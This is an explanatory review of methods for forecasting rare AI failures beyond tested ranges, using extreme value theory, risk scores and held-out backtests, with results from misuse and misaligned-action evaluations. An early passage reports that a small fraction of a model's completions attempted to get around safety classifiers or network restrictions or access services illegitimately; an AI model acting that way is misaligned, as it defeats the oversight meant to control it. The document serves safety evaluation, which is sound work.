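# Testing Tail Forecasts of AI Failures Beyond the Observed Range, and Measuring Their Uncertainty

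## Tail forecasts and how they leave the observed range

A tail forecast is an estimate, based on more common results, of how severe or how frequent an AI system's rarest failures will be. Developers need such estimates because they can test a system on only a small fraction of the inputs it will receive in use. The same problem arose earlier in building sea defences, where engineers must plan for floods worse than any in their limited records. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (Davison, Padoan and Ribatet, 2012) reports that the Dutch Delta Commission chose a standard for the coast of Holland that corresponds to a flood expected once in 10,000 years. Such standards are based on extreme value theory, which researchers have also applied to language models.

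AI models are tested on far fewer queries than they handle in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. OpenAI alone reports more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to fail. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

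A failure can be too rare to appear in most small tests but still occur many times across a large number of completions. In Anthropic's internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5, fewer than 0.01% of completions involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test of 1,000 completions would contain no cases about nine times in ten, while a billion completions would contain about 100,000.

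If a test of m independent inputs produces no failures, counting failures lets a developer rule out only failure rates above about 3/m, with 95% confidence. A test of a million inputs with no failures is therefore compatible with about 3,000 failures in the next billion. To rule out lower rates with the same test, the developer has to know how close the passing results came to failing.

### From pass or fail to a risk score

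Jones and colleagues use the fact that a language model samples its answers, so one query can produce a safe answer nearly every time and an unsafe one occasionally. A query's elicitation probability p is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A tester can estimate p by sampling many answers and counting. If the behaviour is one specific output, the tester can instead compute p from the model's token probabilities. Queries with p = 0.001 and p = 0.000001 will both pass a single-answer test almost every time, although the first is a thousand times more likely to produce the behaviour.

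A risk score is a continuous measure of how close the model comes to failure on an input. It need not involve a probability: for an agent that crosses a grid of squares with traps, Schwarzer and Niekum used expected regret, the reward that the agent loses compared with the best possible route. For language models, both they and Jones and colleagues use

score = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The double logarithm looks odd, but each half does something useful. Taking −log p spreads out the small probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero: 0.001 becomes 6.9 and 0.000001 becomes 13.8. This quantity shrinks towards 0 as p approaches 1. Taking −log again produces a score that rises with risk and has no ceiling. It is −1.93 for p = 0.001, −1.53 for p = 0.01, 0.37 for p = 0.5 and 2.25 for p = 0.9. Any score on an extrapolated line converts back into a valid probability,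 p = exp(−exp(−score)), so a forecast can never exceed 100%.

The survival function S(τ) is the fraction of inputs whose risk score exceeds τ. The tail quantile Q(n) is the score that one input in n exceeds, so S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Since the score rises with p, a forecaster can state Q(n) as an elicitation probability just as well. Jones and colleagues use it to forecast three things:

- the worst-query risk, meaning the highest elicitation probability among n queries, for which they take Q(n) itself;
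- the behaviour frequency, meaning the fraction of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold;
- the aggregate risk, meaning the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once.

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. The worst-query risk depends partly on which queries happen to be drawn. Q(n), the level that a random query exceeds with probability 1/n, is fixed for a given model and distribution of inputs, but the chance that at least one of n random queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% for large n. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would therefore miss the actual worst case by some margin.

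The forecaster bases the estimate on a fit set of smaller or easier-to-obtain data, and may reserve a held-out set of larger, longer or rarer data to test it. The extrapolation ratio R is the size, length or scale being forecast divided by the largest one in the fit set. For example, a forecast for 100,000 queries from a fit set of 1,000 has R = 100, and a forecast for contexts of 128,000 tokens from tests of up to 8,000 has R = 16.

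### Extreme value theory in outline

Extreme value theory does for the largest values in a sample roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Its older form divides the data into blocks of equal size, such as years of daily rainfall, and keeps the largest value in each, called the block maximum. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as the blocks grow, the limit must belong to the generalized extreme value family. Davison and colleagues trace this to a property called max-stability. The wettest day of a century is also the wettest of ten decade maxima, so in the limit the distribution of century maxima must be the distribution of decade maxima, shifted and rescaled, and only the generalized extreme value family meets this requirement.

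Block maxima waste data, since the second-wettest day of one year may beat the wettest of another. The alternative is to choose a high threshold u and keep every value above it. For a high enough threshold, the sizes of these threshold exceedances approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ).

Here σ is a scale parameter, and γ is the shape parameter, which determines the kind of tail. A negative γ means a tail with a finite upper limit, γ = 0 an exponential-like tail, and a positive γ a heavy tail (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*). The condition for all this is mild, and most standard distributions satisfy it, including the normal, Student-t and beta (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed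 Distributions*).

Solving the formula for the quantile turns it into a forecast. If one input in n₀ exceeds the threshold u, then

Q(n) ≈ u + (σ/γ) × [(n/n₀)^γ − 1].

The table applies this with u = 0 and σ = 1, for inputs a thousand and a million times rarer than those at the threshold.

| Shape parameter γ | Kind of tail | Score at 1,000 times rarer | Score at 1,000,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
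| −0.2 | bounded (limit at 5) | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 0 | exponential-like | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.2 | heavy | 14.9 | 74.2 |

A modest change in γ matters little near the threshold and a great deal far from it. For γ = 0, the formula becomes Q(n) ≈ u + σ log(n/n₀), so every tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the score. Equivalently, survival decays exponentially above the threshold, and

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b, with slope a = −1/σ.

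Jones and colleagues use block maxima to derive a straight-line relationship between log survival and score in the far tail. The member of the extreme value family with γ = 0 is the Gumbel distribution, whose survival function at score τ is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(τ − μ)/β), μ sets the location and β sets the scale. Far out in the tail, ε is tiny and survival is nearly equal to ε, so log survival is nearly linear in τ. Their Gumbel-tail method fits this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the fit set and then extends it. In their misuse tests, its forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the outcome 72% of the time.

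The theorem allows any value of γ, so setting it to zero for a language model needs a separate justification. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with the scaling laws of training. A model's loss on text is an average of −log p for the correct words, and it falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes as developers use more computation for training. Searching n queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so the −log p of that query might fall in the same way as n grows. This analogy is a reason to try a straight-line fit, but it doesn't prove that γ is zero. The value of γ also depends on the choice of score. If −log(−log p) has an exponential-like tail all the way out, then log p has a bounded tail, because it cannot exceed zero. Even when γ is zero, the tail may not be straight at any distance that a tester will reach. The normal distribution has γ = 0, for example,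 but its log survival keeps bending downwards.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. What should the developer expect from the worst query in 100,000, or in a billion?

At one query in 100, −log p is 6.91. At one in 1,000 it is 4.61, which is 2/3 as large. Multiplying −log p by 2/3 adds log(1.5), or 0.405, to the score. Extrapolating along the straight line assumes that every further tenfold increase in queries adds the same 0.405, so −log p is multiplied by 2/3 each time. The line's equation is log S = −5.68 × score − 15.58.

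| One query in | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 (observed) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The forecast for 100,000 queries has R = 100, and the forecast for a billion has R = 1,000,000. On this line, about one query in 47 million has an elicitation probability above one half, or about 21 in a billion, even though the fit set may contain no query that came close to failing on most attempts.

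The forecast depends heavily on the functional form, the family of curves assumed to describe the data. The elicitation probability grew tenfold between the two observed points. Extending that growth with a straight line for log p against log n would give a probability of 1 at one query in 100,000 and an impossible probability of 10 at one in a million. Yet this line and the curve used in the forecast both pass exactly through the two observations.

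### Rarer inputs and changed conditions

The example stays within one distribution. The riskiest query in a billion is rarer than the riskiest in a thousand, but it comes from the same source and the same model answers it. For this kind of extrapolation, the limit theorem narrows the possible tails to one family of curves.

Deuber and colleagues, who study extreme outcomes such as very high wages, judge whether a quantile lies beyond the data by the number of observations expected to exceed it. For a fit set of M inputs and a forecast at one in N, that number is M/N, or 1/R. In a simulation, they drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 values each from a heavy-tailed distribution. Once the expected number fell below one, quantiles read off the sample were strongly biased, while extrapolation from the 90th percentile stayed close to the truth on average. The distribution they chose satisfies the theory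 behind the extrapolation, but a language model's risk scores may not.

The theorem also requires the inputs to be independent or only weakly dependent. The threshold has to be high enough for the limit to be a good approximation, which reduces bias, but low enough to leave enough data above it, which reduces noise. Statisticians usually add a condition on how quickly the tail approaches its limiting form so that they can work out the error of an extrapolated quantile. Most importantly, the fit set must come from the distribution that the model will face in use. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume this, and acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries and that users may put a model to new purposes.

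Even a small violation of that assumption can cause a large error in the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two input distributions can be extremely close in both KL divergence and 1-Wasserstein distance and still have tail quantiles arbitrarily far apart once the number of queries, n, is large enough. For example, if one in ten million prompts is of a new kind, no average will change noticeably. But a billion queries will include about a hundred of these prompts, and they may account for all of the worst cases.

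The theorem offers even less support for forecasts about longer contexts or larger models, because each context length and each model has its own distribution of risk scores. A developer who has measured failures at 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and wants a forecast for 256,000 has to predict how the distribution changes with length, not how often a fixed distribution produces a rare value. No limit theorem restricts the change with length or model size to one family of functions. It could follow a power law, level off, or jump. The forecaster picks a functional form because it has fit similar data before, so the case for it is only as strong as that record.

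Engelke and colleagues make a related distinction in statistics between extreme responses (an unusually large outcome) and extreme predictors (an unusually large value of the variable that the outcome depends on). Much of the theory they review for extreme predictors treats the extreme value as a rare draw from the same distribution as the training data. This does not describe a larger model, which developers build on purpose. Other results restrict the curve itself, for instance by assuming that its derivatives outside the observed range stay within the bounds found inside it. A developer could make this assumption about context length, but could not check it without testing the longer contexts. Engelke and colleagues note that regions without data hold no information, so any guarantee about them needs assumptions from elsewhere.

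A forecast of the worst query in a billion for next year's model extrapolates both from common queries to rare ones and from current models to a future one. The theorem covers only the first step.

### Repeated attempts at one prompt

A user may also send the same prompt repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of risk, the inputs a model receives and the outputs it can give to any one input. Query volume falls under the first and repeated attempts under the second.

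For a single prompt with a known elicitation probability p, the forecast needs no tail theory. The probability of at least one failure in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The prompt with p = 0.13 in the worked example would produce the behaviour at least once in ten attempts about 75% of the time. Small values of p are hard to measure. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to five models, first taking one answer per query by choosing the model's most likely word at each step, and then sampling 10,000 answers per query. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its errors accumulate over 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of queries even if every answer were harmless.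 Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, which draws answers from a related model that fails more often and then reweights them. It matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Across a set of prompts, the success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is each prompt's elicitation probability. Prompts with a large p succeed within the first few attempts, so later growth has to come from prompts with a small p. A forecast over attempts therefore depends on the lower end of the distribution of elicitation probabilities, while a forecast over query volume depends on the upper end, so a curve that fits one may fit the other badly. Neither forecast involves a change in conditions, as long as the attempts are independent and the prompt and model stay the same.

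### An act of faith

Even if the distribution does not change, the theorem describes a limit that no fit set reaches. A forecaster must therefore assume that regularities in the unseen part of the tail already hold in the part that the data cover, which Davison and colleagues call "an act of faith". They add that uncertainty can rise sharply further into the tail and make confidence intervals alarmingly wide, and that this seems intrinsic to the problem.

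The worked example shows this sensitivity. Its elicitation probability at the top 0.1% was 0.01, but chance could easily have made it 0.005 or 0.02, because only one query in the fit set is expected to lie that far out. The forecast at one query in 100,000 would then be 0.04 or 0.29 instead of 0.13, and at one in a billion it would be 0.34 or 0.88 instead of 0.67. All of these figures assume that the straight line holds. If the tail bends beyond the thousandth query, the error could be larger, and a thousand queries may be too few to detect the bend.

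## Testing a forecast by holding out the largest values

A developer who has scored many more than a thousand queries can look for such a bend directly. The developer fits the line to a random thousand of them, forecasts the highest scores among the rest, and compares the forecast with the actual scores. This test, called a backtest, measures how far off the method was on data it did not use. It can't show that a forecast for deployment is right, because nobody has data from that range yet.

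### The procedure

Suppose a tester has measured failure rates at context lengths of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and wants a forecast for about a million. The backtest goes as follows:

1. Write down the quantity to forecast, the functional form, the fitting rule and the measure of error.
2. Choose a cutoff, say 16,000 tokens, and fit the curve only to the lengths at or below it.
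3. Forecast the failure rate at every length above the cutoff.
4. Compare each forecast with the measured rate, and record the error next to its extrapolation ratio R (here 2, 4 and 8).
5. Move the cutoff and repeat.

The tester refits the same curve to all six lengths only after the backtest, and then forecasts the rate at a million tokens. The backtest errors are a guide to that forecast's error only if the curve continues beyond 128,000 tokens much as it did below.

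Testing a forecast over query volume needs a different split. The tester draws a fit set of M queries at random and holds out a much larger random set of N queries, so R = N/M. The held-out set reaches further into the tail because it is larger. Sorting the queries by score and holding out the highest ones would remove from the fit set the tail that the forecast extends. The tester can repeat the random split to average out the luck of any one draw. Schwarzer and Niekum, for example, divided 2,300 prompts 200 times into 250 for fitting and 2,050 held out. Repetition can't reveal a kind of prompt that is missing from all 2,300.

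### Why a good fit is not enough

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argue for judging scaling laws by how well they predict held-out results at larger scales. They trained an image classifier on growing amounts of data and fitted a power law with a floor to its error rate, using results from up to 500 million training examples. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fit these results almost equally well. The curve with an exponent of −0.24 fit best, but the one with an exponent of −0.40 came closest to the measured error between one and two billion examples. The results used for fitting contained too little information to show which curve would forecast best.

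Ordinary cross-validation mostly tests interpolation. The tester removes a random tenth of the data, predicts it from the rest, and repeats with the other tenths. Most of the removed points have neighbours on both sides, so almost any smooth curve fitted to the rest will predict them well. To test extrapolation, the tester has to remove all the points at the end of the range.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, measured the difference. They tested 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using images of several sizes. The models' language components had 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers left out one model size, one image size or both, fitted a curve to the share of wrong answers in the remaining data, and predicted the share in the data left out. Each left-out group is called a fold. An endpoint fold contains the smallest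 or largest size, and an interior fold contains one from the middle. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) prediction error for each type of fold, in percentage points.

| Left out | Interior folds | Endpoint folds | Endpoint folds, bounded curve | Impossible predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model size | 4.47 | 7.38 | 7.18 | 6 |
| One image size | 4.56 | 8.29 | 11.79 | 0 |
| Both | 4.59 | 6.97 | 8.26 | 36 |

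All 42 impossible predictions, which were error rates below 0 or above 1, came from endpoint folds. A tester who looked only at interior folds would not have known the curve could produce them. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve bounded between 0 and 1, but its endpoint errors were larger than the original curve's in two of the three designs.

Their endpoint folds combine both ends of the range, but a tail forecast only extrapolates upwards, so the error on the upper fold should be reported separately. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *M3*, for a model that generates streams of stock-market orders. They trained five sizes of the model on four amounts of data each, and held out all four runs of a size together, because the other three runs would have revealed much about the loss of a single held-out run. The average error over the five folds was 0.66%, but three of those folds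 test interpolation and one tests extrapolation downwards. In the remaining fold, a fit to models of up to 366 million parameters predicted the loss of the 1.27-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.53%, at R = 3.5.

A harder test holds out the largest values of two variables at once. In *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, Fu and Zhan (2026) studied document-search models of five sizes, trained on seven amounts of data. They fitted a curve to the three smallest sizes with at most 80,000 training examples, then predicted results for the two largest sizes with 160,000 and 320,000 examples. The largest model was 6.5 times as large as any used in the fit, and the largest training set was 4 times as large. The average prediction error over the four held-out combinations was 4.45%, compared with 3.28% when they held out one model size at a time.

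### Choosing the cutoffs and the ratio

A single cutoff is simple and makes many tasks comparable. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set it at half the largest value in nearly all of their roughly 90 tasks, so R is at most 2. Several nested cutoffs show how the error grows with R, but they provide the fewest tests at large R, where the tester needs them most. If a fit requires at least three of the six context lengths above, the cutoff can be 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. That allows three forecasts at R = 2, two at R = 4 and one at R = 8. The forecast for a million tokens also has R = 8, so only one test extrapolates that far. The six forecasts are also not independent. Three of them are tested against the same measurement at 128,000 tokens, so one odd result there would distort all three tests.

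A backtest should use the same ratio that the developer will use, because a curve can be accurate at a small ratio and wrong at a larger one. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two training methods whose loss seemed to follow a power law in computation. One diverged from its predicted curve at about 10 times the computation used in fitting, and the other at about 30 times. Both curves would probably have passed a backtest at R = 2.

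A forecast for a billion queries, fitted to about a million scored ones, has R = 1,000. A backtest on the same data can match that ratio by fitting to only 1,000 queries, but its forecast is noisier because the fit set is smaller. It also covers a different part of the tail, from one query in a thousand to one in a million rather than from one in a million to one in a billion. The backtest would therefore not reveal a bend in the further range.

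### Keeping the two sides apart

A backtest is too easy if the fit set contains near-copies of the held-out data. Prompts written from one template are near-copies, and so are fine-tuned versions of one base model. Keeping each such group entirely in one set avoids this. Zhao and colleagues faced a similar problem when they resampled their data to estimate uncertainty, because two releases of a benchmark contained the same 800 questions under different labels. They matched the duplicates and kept all questions about an image together. They also started every refit from scratch, without using parameters from a fit to the full data. Information from the held-out set can also leak into the forecast through smaller decisions, such as how many top scores to fit or which outliers to drop, if the tester makes them after seeing all the data.

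For forecasts over query volume, a random split estimates the error when deployment resembles testing, while a split by family of prompt estimates the error when new kinds of prompt arrive. Schwarzer and Niekum compared the two in a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they drew the fit sets only from the mildest family of prompts and the held-out sets from the other families. A developer who expects users to change their behaviour needs both figures. A failure on the split by family doesn't show that the tail line is wrong for a fixed distribution, because that split deliberately changes the distribution.

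The tester must also choose the functional form before looking at the held-out data. In the image-classifier example, the exponent of −0.40 extrapolated best, but only the results above the cutoff revealed this. The example therefore shows that the best fit can mislead, but it doesn't count as a successful forecast. Trying many curves and reporting the one with the lowest held-out error has the same problem. If each of five useless curves has an independent 30% chance of landing close to the outcome by luck, at least one will land close 83% of the time. A tester can instead compare curves at the lower cutoffs, choose one, and save the largest values for a single final test.

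### Measuring the error

Three measures are common for forecasts of a probability. The absolute error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The error in orders of magnitude is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the two, so a tenfold miss counts as 1. The share of under-predictions is the fraction of forecasts that fall below the outcome, which is the more dangerous kind of miss. The table shows all three measures for four invented cases.

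| Forecast | Outcome | Absolute error | Orders of magnitude | Under-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 1.0 | yes |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.3 | yes |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 | yes |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.0 | no |

The absolute error of the first forecast is small, although the risk was ten times higher than predicted. Measuring the error in orders of magnitude corrects this, but it makes the third forecast look far worse than the second. For a developer who expects only a thousand queries, the third miss makes no practical difference, while the second could matter a great deal. The error in orders of magnitude is also undefined when the held-out set contains no failures, because the tester then records a rate of zero, which has no logarithm. The share of under-predictions ignores the size of each miss, and a forecaster can reduce it to zero by always predicting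 certain failure, as in the last row. If the tester averages the errors in orders of magnitude and keeps their signs, a tenfold over-prediction and a tenfold under-prediction cancel out. Dropping the signs prevents this, but then the average doesn't show whether the method tends to predict too high or too low.

The market model's error of 0.53% is small partly because most of the model's loss is a floor of about 5.37 that no increase in size removes. On the curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted, going from 366 million to 1.27 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 0.064, or roughly 1%, so a forecast of no change would also have been wrong by about 1%. The power law's error was about half that, which is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the 0.53% figure suggests.

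### The held-out maximum is itself random

Even a perfect forecast can miss the highest held-out score by a wide margin. In the previous section's worked example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries was 0.13. If the straight line held exactly, the actual worst query would still score between about 0.08 and 0.30 in 90% of held-out sets. The fit set is also random, and Schwarzer and Niekum show that its noise causes a forecast error of the same order even when the tail is exactly exponential.

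A forecaster who knew Q(N) exactly would still seem to under-predict in about 63% of backtests, because that is how often the highest of N scores exceeds Q(N). To be too low only half the time, the forecaster would have to predict the median of the maximum, which is about Q(1.44N).

The lower ranks of the held-out set are less noisy, and they test the forecast at smaller sizes. Each of the N held-out inputs has probability j/N of scoring above Q(N/j), the level forecast for the worst of N/j queries, so on average j of them do. The j-th highest score is therefore close to Q(N/j). Schwarzer and Niekum point out that one held-out set can thus check the forecast for every deployment size up to N. The table shows this for a fit set of 1,000 and a held-out set of 100,000. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the held-out score in units of σ, the tail's scale parameter, assuming an exponential-like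 tail.

| Rank j | Deployment size tested | R | Chance that a perfect forecast is too low | Noise in the held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 63% | 1.28 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 50 | 59% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 54% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 51% | 0.10 |

The tenth-highest score is about a quarter as noisy as the highest, but it tests a forecast only a tenth as far out. The hundredth-highest score involves no extrapolation. Tests at different ranks are also not independent, because they use the same queries and the same fitted line. If the line is too low at rank 1, it will often be too low at ranks 2 and 3. To get independent evidence, the tester needs more held-out sets, ideally for other behaviours and models.

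### Split records in flood statistics

Hydrologists faced the problem of the random maximum much earlier. Garavaglia, Lang and colleagues (2011), in *Reliability and robustness of rainfall compound distribution model*, used a split-sample test that they credit to a 1995 work by Garçon. They divided daily rainfall records from 515 gauges in France, Spain and Switzerland into 25-year periods and paired the periods. For each pair, they fitted a distribution F to one period and found the largest value m in the other. If F is correct, the probability that a 25-year maximum is at most m is F(m)^25. Over many gauges, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one in 20 should be above 0.95.

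With an exponential tail, one maximum in 7 did. With a generalized Pareto tail, whose shape parameter was estimated separately for each gauge and period, one in 5 did. The estimated shape was negative in about 57% of these fits, which implies an upper limit on rainfall, and about 9% of the held-out maxima were above the limit. The generalized Pareto tail did worse because 25 years of data were too few to estimate its extra parameter precisely, even though the family includes the exponential as a special case.

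Garavaglia and colleagues also ran the test on simulated exponential data. One maximum in 11 still exceeded the one-in-20 level, because a scale fitted to a small sample differs from the true one. A tester should therefore compare a method's result with that of a correct model fitted to a sample of the same size. By that standard, one in 7 is a moderate failure. Their own model, which fits a separate exponential tail to each of eight weather patterns, matched the simulation at one in 11. However, neighbouring gauges often record the same storm, so the hundreds of comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

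A separate test measured how much each method's estimates changed from one period to another. For rainfall expected once in 1,000 years, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates averaged 13% of their mean with the exponential tail and 32% with the generalized Pareto. The exponential tail's estimates were more stable but still too low, so stability alone does not show that a method is accurate.

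*Data‐based comparison of frequency analysis methods* (Renard, Kochanek and colleagues, 2013) sets out a general framework for comparing frequency analysis methods by their predictive performance. *A data-based comparison of flood frequency analysis methods used in France* (Kochanek, Renard and colleagues, 2014) compares methods used in practice, from fitted distributions to simulations of rainfall and runoff. *How can we estimate extreme flood risk?*, a summary of the project behind this work by the research institute Irstea, reports that estimates from a distribution fitted to only a few decades of maxima are very inaccurate, and that regional or historical data can help.

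### Current practice in machine learning

In 2022, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that studies of scaling laws often reported the best-fitting parameters without testing any extrapolation. Their own tests showed that this could hide large forecasting errors. For machine translation, they fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 256 million sentence pairs and forecast the result at 512 million. A plain power law missed by roughly 19% to 30%, and their own more flexible curve missed by 1% to 3%.

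The 2026 studies of vision-language, market and document-search models all hold out whole model sizes, so the practice has spread across quite different fields. The ratios are still small because each step up requires training a larger model. When forecasting upwards, the market study reached a ratio of 3.5 and the document-search study 6.5. Scoring another prompt takes much less compute, so backtests over query volume go further. Schwarzer and Niekum used ratios of about 8 to 20, and the main example of Jones and colleagues has a ratio of 100. The worked example's forecast for a billion queries had a ratio of a million.

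## Held-out tests of forecasts over query volume

Jones and colleagues tested their Gumbel-tail method on held-out sets of up to 90,000 queries, and most of its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the observed value. Schwarzer and Niekum later applied the method to prompts from real users, and it under-predicted worst-query risk for all eleven models they tested. In one example, the forecast was about 60 times too low at an extrapolation ratio of only eight.

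### The misuse tests

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. In most tests, the behaviour was producing one specific sentence containing harmful information, and they could compute that sentence's probability without sampling.

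Each test used a fit set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a held-out set of 10,000 to 90,000, both taken from the same pool of 100,000, so R ranged from 10 to 900. The forecast came from the line through the ten highest scores in the fit set and was compared with the highest elicitation probability in the held-out set. The tests used as many non-overlapping pairs of sets as each pool allowed. With 1,000 queries for fitting, that was nine pairs when the held-out set had 10,000 queries, but only one when it had 50,000 or more.

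They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a baseline they call log-normal, which assumes that the risk scores follow a normal distribution. The baseline estimates the mean and standard deviation from all the scores in the fit set, then calculates the expected highest score among n queries. Its log survival bends downwards, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the top ten scores and has a log survival that stays straight. Because the methods differ in both ways, the comparison can't show how much each difference matters.

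The table gives the mean error in orders of magnitude for each size of fit set, averaged over the nine held-out sizes.

| Queries in the fit set | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |
| All sizes | 1.67 | 2.37 |

A tenfold larger fit set cut the Gumbel-tail error by about a third but barely helped the baseline. Most of the extra queries are ordinary, so they improve the baseline's estimate of the average query, but other factors limit its forecast of the worst one. For the Gumbel-tail method, the larger fit set moves the ten highest scores further into the tail, from the top 10% of queries to the top 1%.

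The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of the tests and the log-normal forecast in 72%. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased, so by their standard the Gumbel-tail forecast tends to be too high and the log-normal forecast too low. Both biases are stronger than the comparison with 50% suggests. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts Q(n), and even a perfect forecast of Q(n) is too low about 63% of the time. The log-normal baseline forecasts the expected maximum, which the actual maximum exceeds only about 43% of the time.

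### The 72% and 86% figures

Across all these combinations of sizes, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the outcome 72% of the time. The mean error over all forecasts was 1.67 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least about 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2,500. This minimum assumes that every forecast in the first group was off by a full factor of ten.

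Misses of this size are possible even with mean absolute errors below 0.02, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny. The double logarithm in the risk score also makes small probabilities harder to forecast in relative terms. If a forecast score is too low by 0.1, −log p is about 10% too large. A true elicitation probability of 0.1 would then be forecast as about 0.08, and one of 10⁻²⁰ as about 10⁻²², which is two orders of magnitude too low. The second miss would hardly matter to a developer, since both values are negligible at any realistic number of queries.

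Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. This figure appears in the paper's introduction and in a summary on Anthropic's website. It covers only this combination of sizes (R = 100), while the 72% also covers much smaller fit sets, which gave less accurate forecasts. The fit and held-out sets together use almost the whole pool, so each pairing of substance and model allows at most one separate test, for a maximum of 76. If these tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 86% would run from about 76% to 92%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because all four models received the same queries.

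The detailed results at 90,000 queries are also oddly good. With 100 queries for fitting, the mean error fell from 1.87 orders of magnitude at a held-out size of 80,000 to 1.33 at 90,000. Two such sets from one pool share at least 70,000 queries, so the forecast should not have become so much easier. One possible explanation is that some substances had too few queries left for the largest held-out set, because Jones and colleagues discarded some of the generated queries. If so, the averages at 80,000 and 90,000 would cover different substances, and the 86% figure might leave out some of the harder ones.

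### Behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

Jones and colleagues ran similar tests for the other quantities. The table gives the mean error in orders of magnitude, including for the misaligned actions discussed below.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.29 | 2.52 |
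| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The behaviour-frequency test used the probability of a single key word in the harmful sentence, given the words before it. The forecasts were of how many queries would exceed probability thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The test included only thresholds that fewer than one query in m exceeded, where m is the number of queries in the fit set. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of several thousand.

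The gap is much wider here than for worst-query risk because a forecast that modestly under-predicts the worst score greatly under-predicts how often high scores occur. In the first section's worked example, the two forecasts are close for one query in 100,000: the straight line gave a probability of 0.13, and a normal distribution through the same two observations gives 0.085. But the line puts one query in 47 million above a probability of one half, while the normal distribution puts only one in 72 billion there, about 1,500 times fewer.

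They drew 1,000 random fit sets for each substance, which also shows how much of the error comes from random variation between fit sets. Averaging the logarithms of the 1,000 forecasts cut the Gumbel-tail error from 0.80 to 0.38. A developer normally has only one fit set, so the relevant error is 0.80.

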